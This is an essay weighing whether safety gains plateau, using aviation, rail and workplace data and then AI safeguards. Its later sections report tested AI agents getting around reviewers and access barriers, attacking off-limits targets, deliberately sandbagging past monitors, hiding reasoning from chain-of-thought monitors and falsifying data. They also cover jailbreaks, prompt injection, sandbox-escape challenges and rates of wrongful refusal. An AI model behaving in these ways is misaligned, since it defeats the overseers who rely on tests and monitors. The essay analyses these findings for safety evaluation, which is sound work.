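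If anything, the examples in the article point the other way. A chemical company decided that its operators were holding safety back, so it rewrote all its operating procedures. The results disappointed managers, and a second rewrite a couple of years later did no better. The problem was that the company had arranged tasks and equipment in a way that made mistakes easy. At a mattress factory, shipping workers kept injuring their backs despite training in how to lift. The injuries almost disappeared once the factory changed the order in which batches arrived, because workers no longer had to stack and restack them. In both cases the measures that failed were procedures or training, which the hierarchy of controls ranks low.

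Stricoff and Yanowitz recommend organisational learning, which they also sold advice on, and they chose their examples from their own work. They cite national statistics for the plateau but don't give the figures.

Christopher Hart of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, wrote in *Stuck on a Plateau* (2004) that the worldwide rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen for about 30 years and then remained "stubbornly constant". He used Boeing's data up to 2002. He listed seven other fields with the same problem: other kinds of transport, health care, national security, chemical manufacturing, public utilities, information infrastructure protection, and nuclear power. He gave a data source only for aviation.

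According to Hart, the usual response to an accident had been to blame, retrain or punish the last person who made a mistake, and this achieved less and less as accident rates stabilised. He doesn't claim that better equipment had stopped helping. He asks how many people in every thousand must trip over a step before anyone considers changing it, for example by painting it, lighting it or replacing it with a ramp. Hart wanted industries to design systems that make mistakes less likely and less harmful, and to collect reports of small problems before several of them combine into an accident. The redesign is largely technical and the reporting largely organisational.

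Transport Canada does make that claim, allowing for "a few notable exceptions". But its premise, that most remaining accidents have human or organisational causes, doesn't support the conclusion. When a pilot flies into a mountain in cloud, the cause is human error, but a device that warns of the mountain could have prevented the crash.

The strongest version of the plateau claim is that there is a limit to how safe any system can become. *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, a set of slides by the French physician and safety specialist Amalberti, places activities on a scale of fatal risk. Himalayan mountaineering is near one in a hundred. Scheduled airlines, nuclear power and European railways are near one in a million, beside a line labelled "No system beyond this point". The chart doesn't specify whether the risk is per flight, per hour or per year, which makes the limit hard to test.

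Amalberti also suggests why progress might slow. He divides safety into a part that rules and constraints impose and a part that comes from people's skill in handling surprises. In his view, large gains in the first always damage the second. If each new rule removed as much safety from skill as it added through protection, total safety would stop rising. The slides give this as a formula without measurements, so they don't show how large the loss is. Organisational measures would also cause this loss, since most of the rules he has in mind are procedures and regulations.

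Some evidence supports Hart's inclusion of health care. Amalberti cites a Dutch study of 11,883 patient records, in which the share of patients who suffered an adverse event rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008. He attributes the general lack of progress partly to ambition, since doctors operate on ever older patients and adopt new treatments quickly. If he is right, the hazard grew, and hospitals may have become better at safety even though the figures did not improve.

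### Deaths in the air kept falling

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculates passenger deaths per boarding worldwide. MIT News reports his figures in *Study*, and the last column of the table is calculated from them.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Fall in risk from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 53% |
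| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 42% |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, enough to halve it every decade, and the steepest fall came after Hart wrote. Barnett remarks that people might expect some irreducible level of risk, yet the chance of dying keeps dropping. Absolute gains shrank, from about 1.5 fewer deaths per million boardings at the first step in the table to 0.05 fewer at the last, but the proportional decline shows no levelling off in half a century of data.

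The series doesn't record what airlines, manufacturers and governments spent, however, so each halving may have cost more than the one before.

Hart's plateau and Barnett's progress could also both be real, because they use different measures. If every flight carries the same number of people, then

deaths per boarding = fatal accidents per flight × average share of people on board who die.

Suppose one flight in a million has a fatal accident and each flight carries 100 people. The death rate is one per million boardings if everyone on board dies, but one per 10 million if only ten die, although the accident rate is the same. Better fire protection or stronger seats would therefore lower Barnett's figure without changing Hart's. A cargo plane crash raises Hart's figure but not Barnett's. Barnett also includes deliberate attacks, so part of his improvement may come from airport security.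 A few years without progress could easily go unnoticed in his ten-year averages.

Even on Hart's measure, progress resumed. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, the rate of fatal accidents on Western-built jets (with a few other types) fell from 0.39 per million flights in 2005 to 0.09 in 2025. Single years are noisy, but the rate also fell between two five-year periods in figures from the airlines' trade body. The International Air Transport Association (2026) counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

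These rates are well below one in a million, the safest level on Amalberti's scale. In the two safer of Barnett's three groups of countries, passengers faced about one death per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. Amalberti may have meant a different unit, but one in a million has not been a fixed limit for airlines per flight or per boarding.

Deaths per boarding were 36.5 times as frequent in Barnett's third group of countries as in the safest group. He points out that the third group could in theory catch up faster by applying lessons others have already learned. Much of the remaining risk in aviation may therefore depend on how widely countries use existing technical and organisational measures, rather than on new inventions.

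### Has aviation flattened again since 2019?

IATA publishes a third measure, fatality risk. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one, one that kills half counts as a half, and IATA divides the total by the number of flights. Fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board in 2025, compared with seven accidents and 244 deaths in 2024. Two accidents, the crash of Air India flight 171 and the collision of PSA Airlines flight 5342 with a military helicopter near Washington, caused more than 77% of the 2025 deaths.

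One bad year is weak evidence that the underlying danger has changed. The average for 2021–2025 was six fatal accidents a year. If accidents happen independently at that rate, about one year in four will have eight or more.

According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–2016 to 0.12 in 2015–2019, and has since stayed between 0.10 and 0.13. The five-year average rate of all accidents also fell quickly, then stayed at about 1.3 per million flights from 2021 onwards. This could be the start of a new plateau, but it could also be an effect of the pandemic, when airlines flew much less, or of IATA changing its definition of an accident in 2023 and again in 2025. Two separate five-year periods with the same average are not enough to decide between these explanations.

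Norwegian railways show how long the wait for an answer can be. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, took up Amalberti's ideas and tried to find out whether a very safe system stops improving. They modelled the expected number of accidents in period *t* as

λ(*t*) = α*k*ₜe^(β*t*),

where *k*ₜ is the distance that trains travelled, α is a constant and β is the trend. A negative β means that each train-kilometre is becoming safer. For all accidents together, the risk fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, and for most types it fell by 3–5% a year.

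The trend in the worst accidents was much harder to measure, because only 23 collisions, derailments and crashes into fixed objects killed people in those 50 years. For 2011, the model estimated 0.171 such accidents a year, or about one every six years. At that rate, the probability of a decade without one is 18%. If a new safeguard halved the rate, the probability would be 43%. A decade with no accidents, or with one or two, is therefore compatible with either rate. Elvik and Voll conclude that people running such a system can't always tell whether risk is still falling or has levelled off.

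Railway managers hoped that reports of minor incidents would fill the gap. Norwegian staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. The increase might mean that hazards were getting out of control, that staff were catching more of them, or only that people had become more willing to report. Elvik and Voll compared the reports with accidents and found the evidence inconclusive. A rise in reports would be just as ambiguous in the system of shared incident data that Hart wanted for aviation.

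They also found that people adapt to safeguards. Norwegian trains passed a stop signal about 700 times a year, mostly because the signal was faulty or had changed too late. Several further barriers prevented collisions, including, on most lines, automatic train control, which brakes a train that is approaching a stop signal too fast. Some drivers had begun to rely on it, and one told interviewers that he sometimes used it to stop the train. Such reliance can cancel part of a technical safeguard's benefit, and accident figures would then improve less than engineers expected.

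Elvik and Voll infer from rail accidents that safety routines which depend on memory are likely to be unreliable. In 2010 a set of empty container wagons rolled out of a shunting yard and down to Oslo harbour after an operator released the track brake by mistake. A rule required staff to apply the parking brake to any train left for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard knew about it. In 1993 a driver set off with the parking brake on. When he stopped and got out to release it, the locomotive rolled away and hit a local train, killing several people.

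### What made flying safer?

Some of the progress since the 1990s can be traced to particular equipment, such as terrain-warning systems. These compare the aircraft's position and path with the ground ahead and sound an alarm to help prevent controlled flight into terrain, an accident in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. The systems came into use gradually on third-generation jets, which entered service from 1980 and also had electronic displays and better navigation. According to Airbus, these jets had 87% fewer fatal accidents of this kind per flight than the second generation.

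Over the past 20 years, the share of flights on aircraft with modern navigation and terrain warnings grew from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 94%. As a rough estimate, if the equipment prevents 87% of such crashes, and unequipped aircraft are otherwise just as safe, then extending it from 68% to 99% of flights would cut the rate by about two-thirds. Improvements to the equipment and better crew training may explain some of the remaining fall. The accident rates are also ten-year averages, so the earlier one includes years when fewer aircraft had the equipment.

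Loss of control in flight was the largest cause of fatal jet accidents over the same 20 years. On fourth-generation jets, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Flight-envelope protection limits commands that would take the aircraft outside safe flight, such as into a stall or an extreme bank. Airbus reports 91% fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight on these jets than on the third generation.

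Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of all fourth-generation flights in 2025. The comparison also leaves out deliberate acts and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation jet. Investigators had not yet established the cause of that crash. In the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation jets had 0.04 fatal accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 0.14 for the third generation. Fourth-generation jets made well over 100 million flights in that time, so adding the Air India crash would raise their rate by less than 0.01.

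A more serious difficulty is that aircraft generations differ in more than their equipment. The 91% figure covers the whole life of each generation, and third-generation jets made more of their flights in earlier years, when training and air traffic control may have been worse. Comparing the two generations over the same ten years avoids this problem. In that period, the third generation had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights and the fourth had none. But airlines that can afford new jets may also have better pilots, maintenance and airports, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

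New equipment takes decades to reach most of the fleet. In 2007 Airbus began fitting technology that helps prevent aircraft from running off the runway, and by 2025 only about 18% of the world's jets had it. Fourth-generation jets were already in service when Stricoff and Yanowitz described the plateau, but they still made up only 59% of flights in 2025. The worldwide accident rate can therefore stay flat for years after engineers find a way to lower it. If the whole difference between the generations came from the aircraft, replacing the remaining third-generation jets would roughly halve today's rate of fatal accidents without new inventions.

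### Incident data and audits

Hart expected the next gains to come from sharing information about incidents. His office had proposed a worldwide network in which airlines would pool reports from flight crews, air traffic controllers and mechanics. An airline could then correct a problem that another had already met, and events that looked isolated at each company might prove to be part of a trend. But frontline workers had good reason to stay silent, because they feared punishment by managers or regulators, embarrassing publicity, criminal prosecution and lawsuits.

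The network's effect on accidents is hard to establish. Hart admits that nobody can prove a programme prevented a crash, and airline safety managers had trouble getting money for the work for this reason. The first few airlines to start such programmes reported quick, unexpected savings on operations and maintenance, and Hart thought such savings might help the programmes spread if companies could demonstrate them. The savings would give an airline a good reason to pay for a programme, but they don't show how many lives it saves.

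IATA keeps a registry of airlines that have passed its Operational Safety Audit, which checks how an airline manages and runs its operations. IATA reports that in 2025, airlines on the registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55. The rate for registered airlines was more than 60% lower, but the audits may not account for all of that difference.

However, IATA notes that audited airlines mostly fly jets, while the others use many more small turboprops, and turboprops had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets. Its figures imply about 3.7 million turboprop flights in 2025 and 8.2 million flights by unaudited airlines. If unaudited airlines had made all those turboprop flights and audits had no effect, their accident rate would still have been about 2.4 per million flights, close to the 2.55 that IATA recorded.

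This is an extreme case, because IATA's member airlines also fly turboprops, and all members that IATA can audit are on the registry. A fairer comparison is between members and the world average for each type of aircraft, shown here for 2021–2025.

| Per million flights | All airlines | IATA members |
|---|---|---|
| Jet accidents | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Turboprop accidents | 3.70 | 1.16 |
| Jet fatality risk | 0.04 | 0.02 |
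| Turboprop fatality risk | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The difference in accidents between IATA members and other airlines is now much smaller for jets but still large for turboprops, though location may account for some of the turboprop difference. African airlines had 14.4 turboprop accidents per million flights over these years, and an African airline outside IATA may face poorer runways and weaker regulation as well as lacking an audit. Safe airlines may also be more likely to seek and pass an audit. Following the same airlines before and after their first audit would be a better test of the audit's effect than comparing members with other airlines.

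The same problem affects any attempt to divide the credit for safer flying. New jets, terrain warnings, teamwork training, safety management systems and audits all spread during the same few decades, often at the same airlines. Airbus has a commercial interest in praising its technology, but it also credits regulation, training and safety culture. According to MIT News, Barnett suggests a similar mix, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of US aviation agencies, but in his paper he mainly measures the trend rather than explaining it.

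Some technical and organisational contributions to safety can't be separated, even in principle. A terrain alarm prevents a crash only if the crew responds at once, and training crews to respond is no use without the alarm. When the lack of either one would have led to a crash, it makes little sense to give each a percentage of the credit. A budget-holder can still ask whether another million would do more if spent on a better alarm or on more simulator practice, but accident rates for the whole industry don't show which.

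### A plateau in British workplaces

Serious harm at work in Great Britain has been harder to reduce. Accidents killed 495 workers in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26, according to CIR Magazine's *Workplace deaths near historic lows in Great Britain*. The last figure is provisional, but it is the lowest on record outside the pandemic years. Deaths per 100,000 workers also fell over the long term, but they have been "broadly flat" for the last decade or so, leaving the pandemic aside, according to *124 workers killed in work-related accidents in 2024/25 (RIDDOR)* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator.

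Safeguards did not cause all of the earlier fall in the death rate. HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* gives a rate of 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing, about 22 times the average of 0.37. When people leave farms and building sites for offices, the national rate falls even if no job has become safer. Once that movement slows, the rate may level off even if safety work is as effective as before.

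The plateau may also be due to some employers not using known safety measures, so it isn't evidence that engineers have run out of ideas. Falls from height killed 31 of the 126 workers, more than any other cause, although builders have long known about guard rails and safe platforms. Workers aged 60 and over are 12% of the workforce but suffered about a third of the deaths, so an ageing workforce could also hide some improvement.

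Cooper describes a longer plateau in *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs for addressing serious injuries*. Between 1986 and 2018, minor injuries that kept people off work fell by about 66%, but deaths and serious injuries together stayed at around 24,000 a year. During this time, British employers and regulators introduced safety culture programmes, management standards and several new sets of safety regulations. If organisational measures could reliably end a plateau, deaths and serious injuries should have fallen during this period.

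Cooper, a safety consultant, calls his article an opinion piece, and his figures need careful interpretation. Only about 1% of his serious cases are deaths, so the flat line mainly reflects injuries and is consistent with the fall in deaths since 1981. He used counts rather than rates because changes in the employment data made rates hard to compare, but a steady count in a growing workforce means a falling risk per worker. Reporting rules also changed in 1996 and in 2012, after which employers wrongly reported many serious injuries as minor.

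He nevertheless credits safety culture, which arrived around 1990, with starting a decline in injuries, because they began to fall at about that time. But the economy was changing too, and in his own data serious injuries tend to fall when unemployment rises. Trials that compare workplaces with and without a safety measure are better evidence than a coincidence in timing.

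## Are safeguards on AI systems levelling off?

The record for AI safeguards is much shorter than the one for aircraft. Most published series begin in 2024 or later and compare only two or three models. Most safeguards have kept improving over that period, some quickly. The main exception is monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning, which became less dependable in 2026. None of the series includes what developers spent, so they don't show whether each improvement cost more than the last.

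### Hours of expert work

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safety training and filters, and a universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures safeguards by how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It covers models released up to October 2025 and compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the institute's testers defeated the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

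That is a large gain, but it comes from only two systems and one of the most heavily defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads the institute's red team, shows how uneven the protection was. Safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological requests, but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones.

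The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the work needed to defeat the best safeguards has risen from minutes to hours. Recording only whether a system could be defeated would miss this improvement and could make safeguards appear to have levelled off, because the failure rate was 100% throughout.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) describes what may be the same test, in which the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had given them. Six hours is slightly less than the seven in the earlier biology test, but the topics differ. It could be a large improvement on the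 10 minutes Davies reported for requests outside biology, although the models may come from different developers.

The time experts need to break safeguards also depends on their tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such a tool lets an expert do seven hours' work in one, measured protection falls to a seventh even though the safeguards are unchanged. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

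The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, so better models don't automatically come with better protection. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company put into building and testing its defences. If that is right, returns had not yet levelled off, because the companies that tried harder got better protection. However, the institute had no spending figures to report, so this is an informed judgement rather than a measured return.

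### What stricter refusals cost

A model that refused every question about biology would be safe from biological misuse but useless to biologists, so progress in refusing harmful requests has to be measured together with wrongful refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both for three successive models, the latest of which was released in September 2026. A system card is a developer's published report of its tests on a new model. The table converts the card's scores on biology requests into error rates.

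| Error | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to a severely dangerous request | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answer to a request with both good and bad uses | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Wrongful refusal of a harmless request | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol let through a few more dangerous requests than GPT-5.5 (first row), probably because it wrongly refused far fewer harmless ones (third row). In the summer of 2026, the first row alone would have suggested that safety training was getting worse. Astra is stricter than Sol and wrongly refuses twice as many harmless requests. It still makes fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in all three rows, which a stricter setting alone could not achieve, so the method itself must have improved.

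An outside test found a smaller improvement and a larger rise in wrongful refusals. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio sent requests to each model with its safeguards on. Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra failed to refuse 17.1%, but wrongful refusals rose from 1% with Sol to 4.7% with Astra. Astra's miss rate was also far above the 0.2% in OpenAI's own test, which shows how much the results depend on which requests the tester includes.

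If 1,000 out of a million biology requests were dangerous, Astra would refuse 167 more of them than Sol at SecureBio's refusal rates. It would also refuse about 37,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 220 for each additional dangerous one. The real ratio should be lower, because everyday questions are probably easier to classify than test questions. But harmless requests are so much more common that wrongful refusals may limit how strict a filter can be long before engineers run out of ways to make it stricter.

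Vetting users can ease this limit. OpenAI runs a programme that gives vetted security professionals a less restricted version of its models. On tests that involve writing a trial attack to confirm a software flaw, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the programme's. The vetting is an organisational measure, and it allows the technical safeguard to be much stricter for everyone else.

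One part of OpenAI's system does seem to have stopped improving. Besides training models to refuse, the company runs a separate AI monitor that blocks dangerous answers before users see them. In OpenAI's tests, which consist mainly of difficult cases, this monitor performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5, two releases earlier. OpenAI may have put its effort into training the model instead. The result is a reason to ask what the company tried, since a safeguard that nobody worked on would look the same as one that had reached its limit.

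One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. The search found further jailbreaks that helped with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms, with more access than ordinary users, then found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. Without a comparable figure for earlier models, nobody outside the company can tell whether finding the next jailbreak is taking more effort.

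### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Bengio and colleagues plot the attack success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly over this period, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

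Whether further progress looks fast or slow depends heavily on how many tries the measure allows. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the average number of attempts needed for a success is 1/*p*. The table applies this to a safeguard that becomes ten times better at each step.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 100 | Average attempts needed |
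|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 63% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 |

In the first column, each gain is a tenth of the one before. In the middle column, the gains are 37, 54 and 8.5 percentage points, so the second improvement is worth more than the first. In the last column, the gains keep growing. The expert hours measured by the UK institute behave much like the last column because they count the work an attacker must do, which is partly why that series looks so impressive.

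How many attempts a safeguard must withstand depends on the attacker. Against someone who can try 10,000 times, even the safeguard in the bottom row has a 63% chance of failing, and improvements beyond that level would be the most valuable. A developer that judges its safeguards by single attempts could therefore stop investing just before further work would start to defeat persistent attackers.

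OpenAI's figures for Astra show the same effect. In the company's automated test of prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of only 3.56 percentage points, but it cut failures about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The gain was smaller in an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold improvement instead of an 18-fold one.

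The training probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI trained Astra against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red in the internal test. A model should do best against the kind of attack it was trained on. OpenAI's test on a fixed set of jailbreaks is also skewed, because it contains prompts that OpenAI's attackers designed to defeat earlier models. Those models were bound to do badly on it, so the comparison exaggerates Astra's progress. As a check, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker kept out of training. It also tested Astra against attackers that adjust their approach after each answer, and Astra improved on earlier models there too.

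Gray Swan's attacks were fixed in advance and came from competitions in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so their inventors had been practising on other models. People who could study Astra and adapt their attacks would probably succeed more often. Gray Swan's result is therefore good evidence that old attacks work less well on Astra, but weaker evidence of how well Astra will resist attacks written for it.

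The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. If every attempt on Astra had the same 0.6% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time, compared with about 88% for Sol. But the 8.5% is an average over many situations. At the other extreme, Astra might always fail in 8.5% of them and never in the rest, so extra attempts would not raise the success rate. An engineer would limit the number of attempts in the first case and repair a few specific weaknesses in the second.

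Scores on a test can also level off because the test has become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right, and its model now scores 99.99% on a test of whether users can override a developer's instructions. Scores on those tests would stay flat near the maximum whether the risk from harder attacks rose or fell.

### Do newer models behave better?

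Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people from using AI to cause harm. An AI agent can also do something harmful that nobody requested, such as bypassing a restriction to finish its task. OpenAI's tests show large improvements in avoiding such behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
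| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused harm or broke rules in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It built several of them after Astra's training had finished, which makes it less likely that the model had learned the right answers. To see how the models behave in more typical use, the company replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each one. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra did worse in one category, searching for passwords and other credentials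 more often than Sol.

The office-work test also provides a rare direct measurement of how one safeguard affects the value of another. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. The policy lowered the rate of bad outcomes by 10.8 percentage points with Sol (from 18.8% to 8.0%), but by only 0.4 points with Astra (from 3.4% to 3.0%).

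Part of this fall was unavoidable, since a model that rarely misbehaves leaves little for the policy to prevent. But the share of bad outcomes that the policy prevented also fell, from 57% to 12%. If it had still prevented 57%, Astra's rate would have been about 1.4%. Better training apparently eliminated many of the failures that the policy used to prevent, as one would expect from overlapping safeguards. The policy still reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed at about 4.5%. A team deciding what to do next would learn more from those remaining leaks than from the overall average.

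Tests by the UK institute point to a different conclusion. Its researchers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident, to see whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Astra could not reach any real system. It took harmful action of this kind outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

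The UK AI Security Institute later reported that Astra carries out such attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models did, although OpenAI had measured a fall from 55.4% to zero on similar behaviour. Both results can be correct. OpenAI planted two specific temptations inside an exercise, whereas the institute tested models in a whole simulated internet. OpenAI cautions in its system card that a zero in its exercise is limited evidence about other tasks. Astra is also better at hacking than earlier models, so it may attempt attacks that they could not have planned.

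The simulation also may not show what Astra would do in a real environment. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it has correctly recognised as simulated. But the institute says that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking harmful action.

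The most practical finding is that clearer instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. This took only a few words, but someone still has to make sure that every exercise includes them, so even this easy technical gain depends on an organisation's routine.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Modern models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read it and raise an alarm if the model is planning something it shouldn't. This safeguard may reveal an intention before the model acts on it, and may expose harmful actions that would otherwise look like honest mistakes. It works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters.

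They do so less reliably with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this decline among the most important points about the launch. OpenAI measures how well a model can control its chain of thought by giving it a problem and an instruction about how to word its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can control its wording this well might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought.

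The UK institute found the same trend with its own test, in which compliance rose from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. It also measured how hard a mathematics problem each model can solve without writing any reasoning, which matters because a monitor has less to read when a model can work out more silently. Sol solved problems that take a person 3.6 minutes and Astra solved problems that take 30.9 minutes, although Astra may have seen some of them in training.

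How much this matters depends on what else the monitor can see. In one test, OpenAI told models to secretly sabotage a copy of its systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the model's reasoning. But a monitor that was tuned to this test and could also see the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and sometimes failed to give an attempt the top priority level, which alerts the security team.

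A model's actions reveal less when it misbehaves by doing badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. A model might sandbag to hide a dangerous ability from its testers. OpenAI told both models, Sol and Astra, to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none from either model, even with access to everything they wrote. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

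These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor. The behavioural tests suggest that it is less inclined than Sol to misbehave. In one experiment, however, Astra left more out of its reasoning when researchers merely mentioned that a monitor would read it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so its reasoning on tasks that require a lot of written thought remains visible for now.

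OpenAI's monitor depended on a weakness of earlier models that disappeared as the models improved. This differs from diminishing returns, where each extra unit of monitoring adds less while everything else stays the same. Spending more on the same monitor would probably recover only part of the loss. OpenAI is looking into other methods, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity. The UK institute tried that approach in 2025 to detect sandbagging. It worked well on small models but was less accurate on a larger model with a complex task. This area may therefore need research into new methods more than further refinement of the old one.

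### A larger hazard behind the same safeguard

An unchanged safeguard can appear to fail because the model behind it has become more dangerous. OpenAI isolates this effect by giving models 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that help keep AI systems inside a sandbox, and counting how many each model can break. Sol broke one and Astra broke ten, so the share that held fell from 95% to 55% even though the software was the same. In practice, OpenAI surrounds such components with further layers, so breaking one would not be enough to escape.

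The overall risk depends on both this result and the behavioural results, which makes it hard to judge. In the replayed coding tasks, serious misbehaviour fell by about half from Sol to Astra. If the chance that an attempt gets through a given barrier rose tenfold at the same time, serious misbehaviour would get through that barrier almost five times as often. This figure is only an illustration, because the two tests measure different things. Training could still reduce misbehaviour while incidents became more common, and a board that saw only the incidents might cut the training budget.

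The UK institute estimated at the end of 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling at least every eight months. If the possible harm grew in proportion, the failure rate of safeguards would have to halve every eight months, or fall eightfold over two years, to keep the expected harm constant.

Even perfect safeguards on the leading models would not remove all of the hazard. The institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off its filters, and research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues shows that a little extra training can often undo its built-in protections. The institute therefore values strong safeguards on leading systems mainly because they give other people time to fix software flaws or prepare defences. On this view, if a safeguard will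 already hold until open models catch up, strengthening it adds little.

Technical progress might still come from protecting open models. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the training data appears to withstand later tampering better than the alternatives, although developers can't be sure of finding all the dangerous material. The method seems to work better for complex dangers, such as help with weapons, than for simple ones, such as offensive language. Work on it is at an early stage, so its returns have had little time to diminish.

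### Tests that models recognise

All these measurements assume that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere, and that assumption is weakening. In the replayed coding tasks, Sol's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 2.8% of the time, while Astra's did so 9.6% of the time. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in about half of its samples when Astra was reasoning at maximum effort. Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of Apollo's runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But because Astra so often showed awareness that it might be in a test, and because Apollo had little time, Apollo doesn't regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence in either direction.

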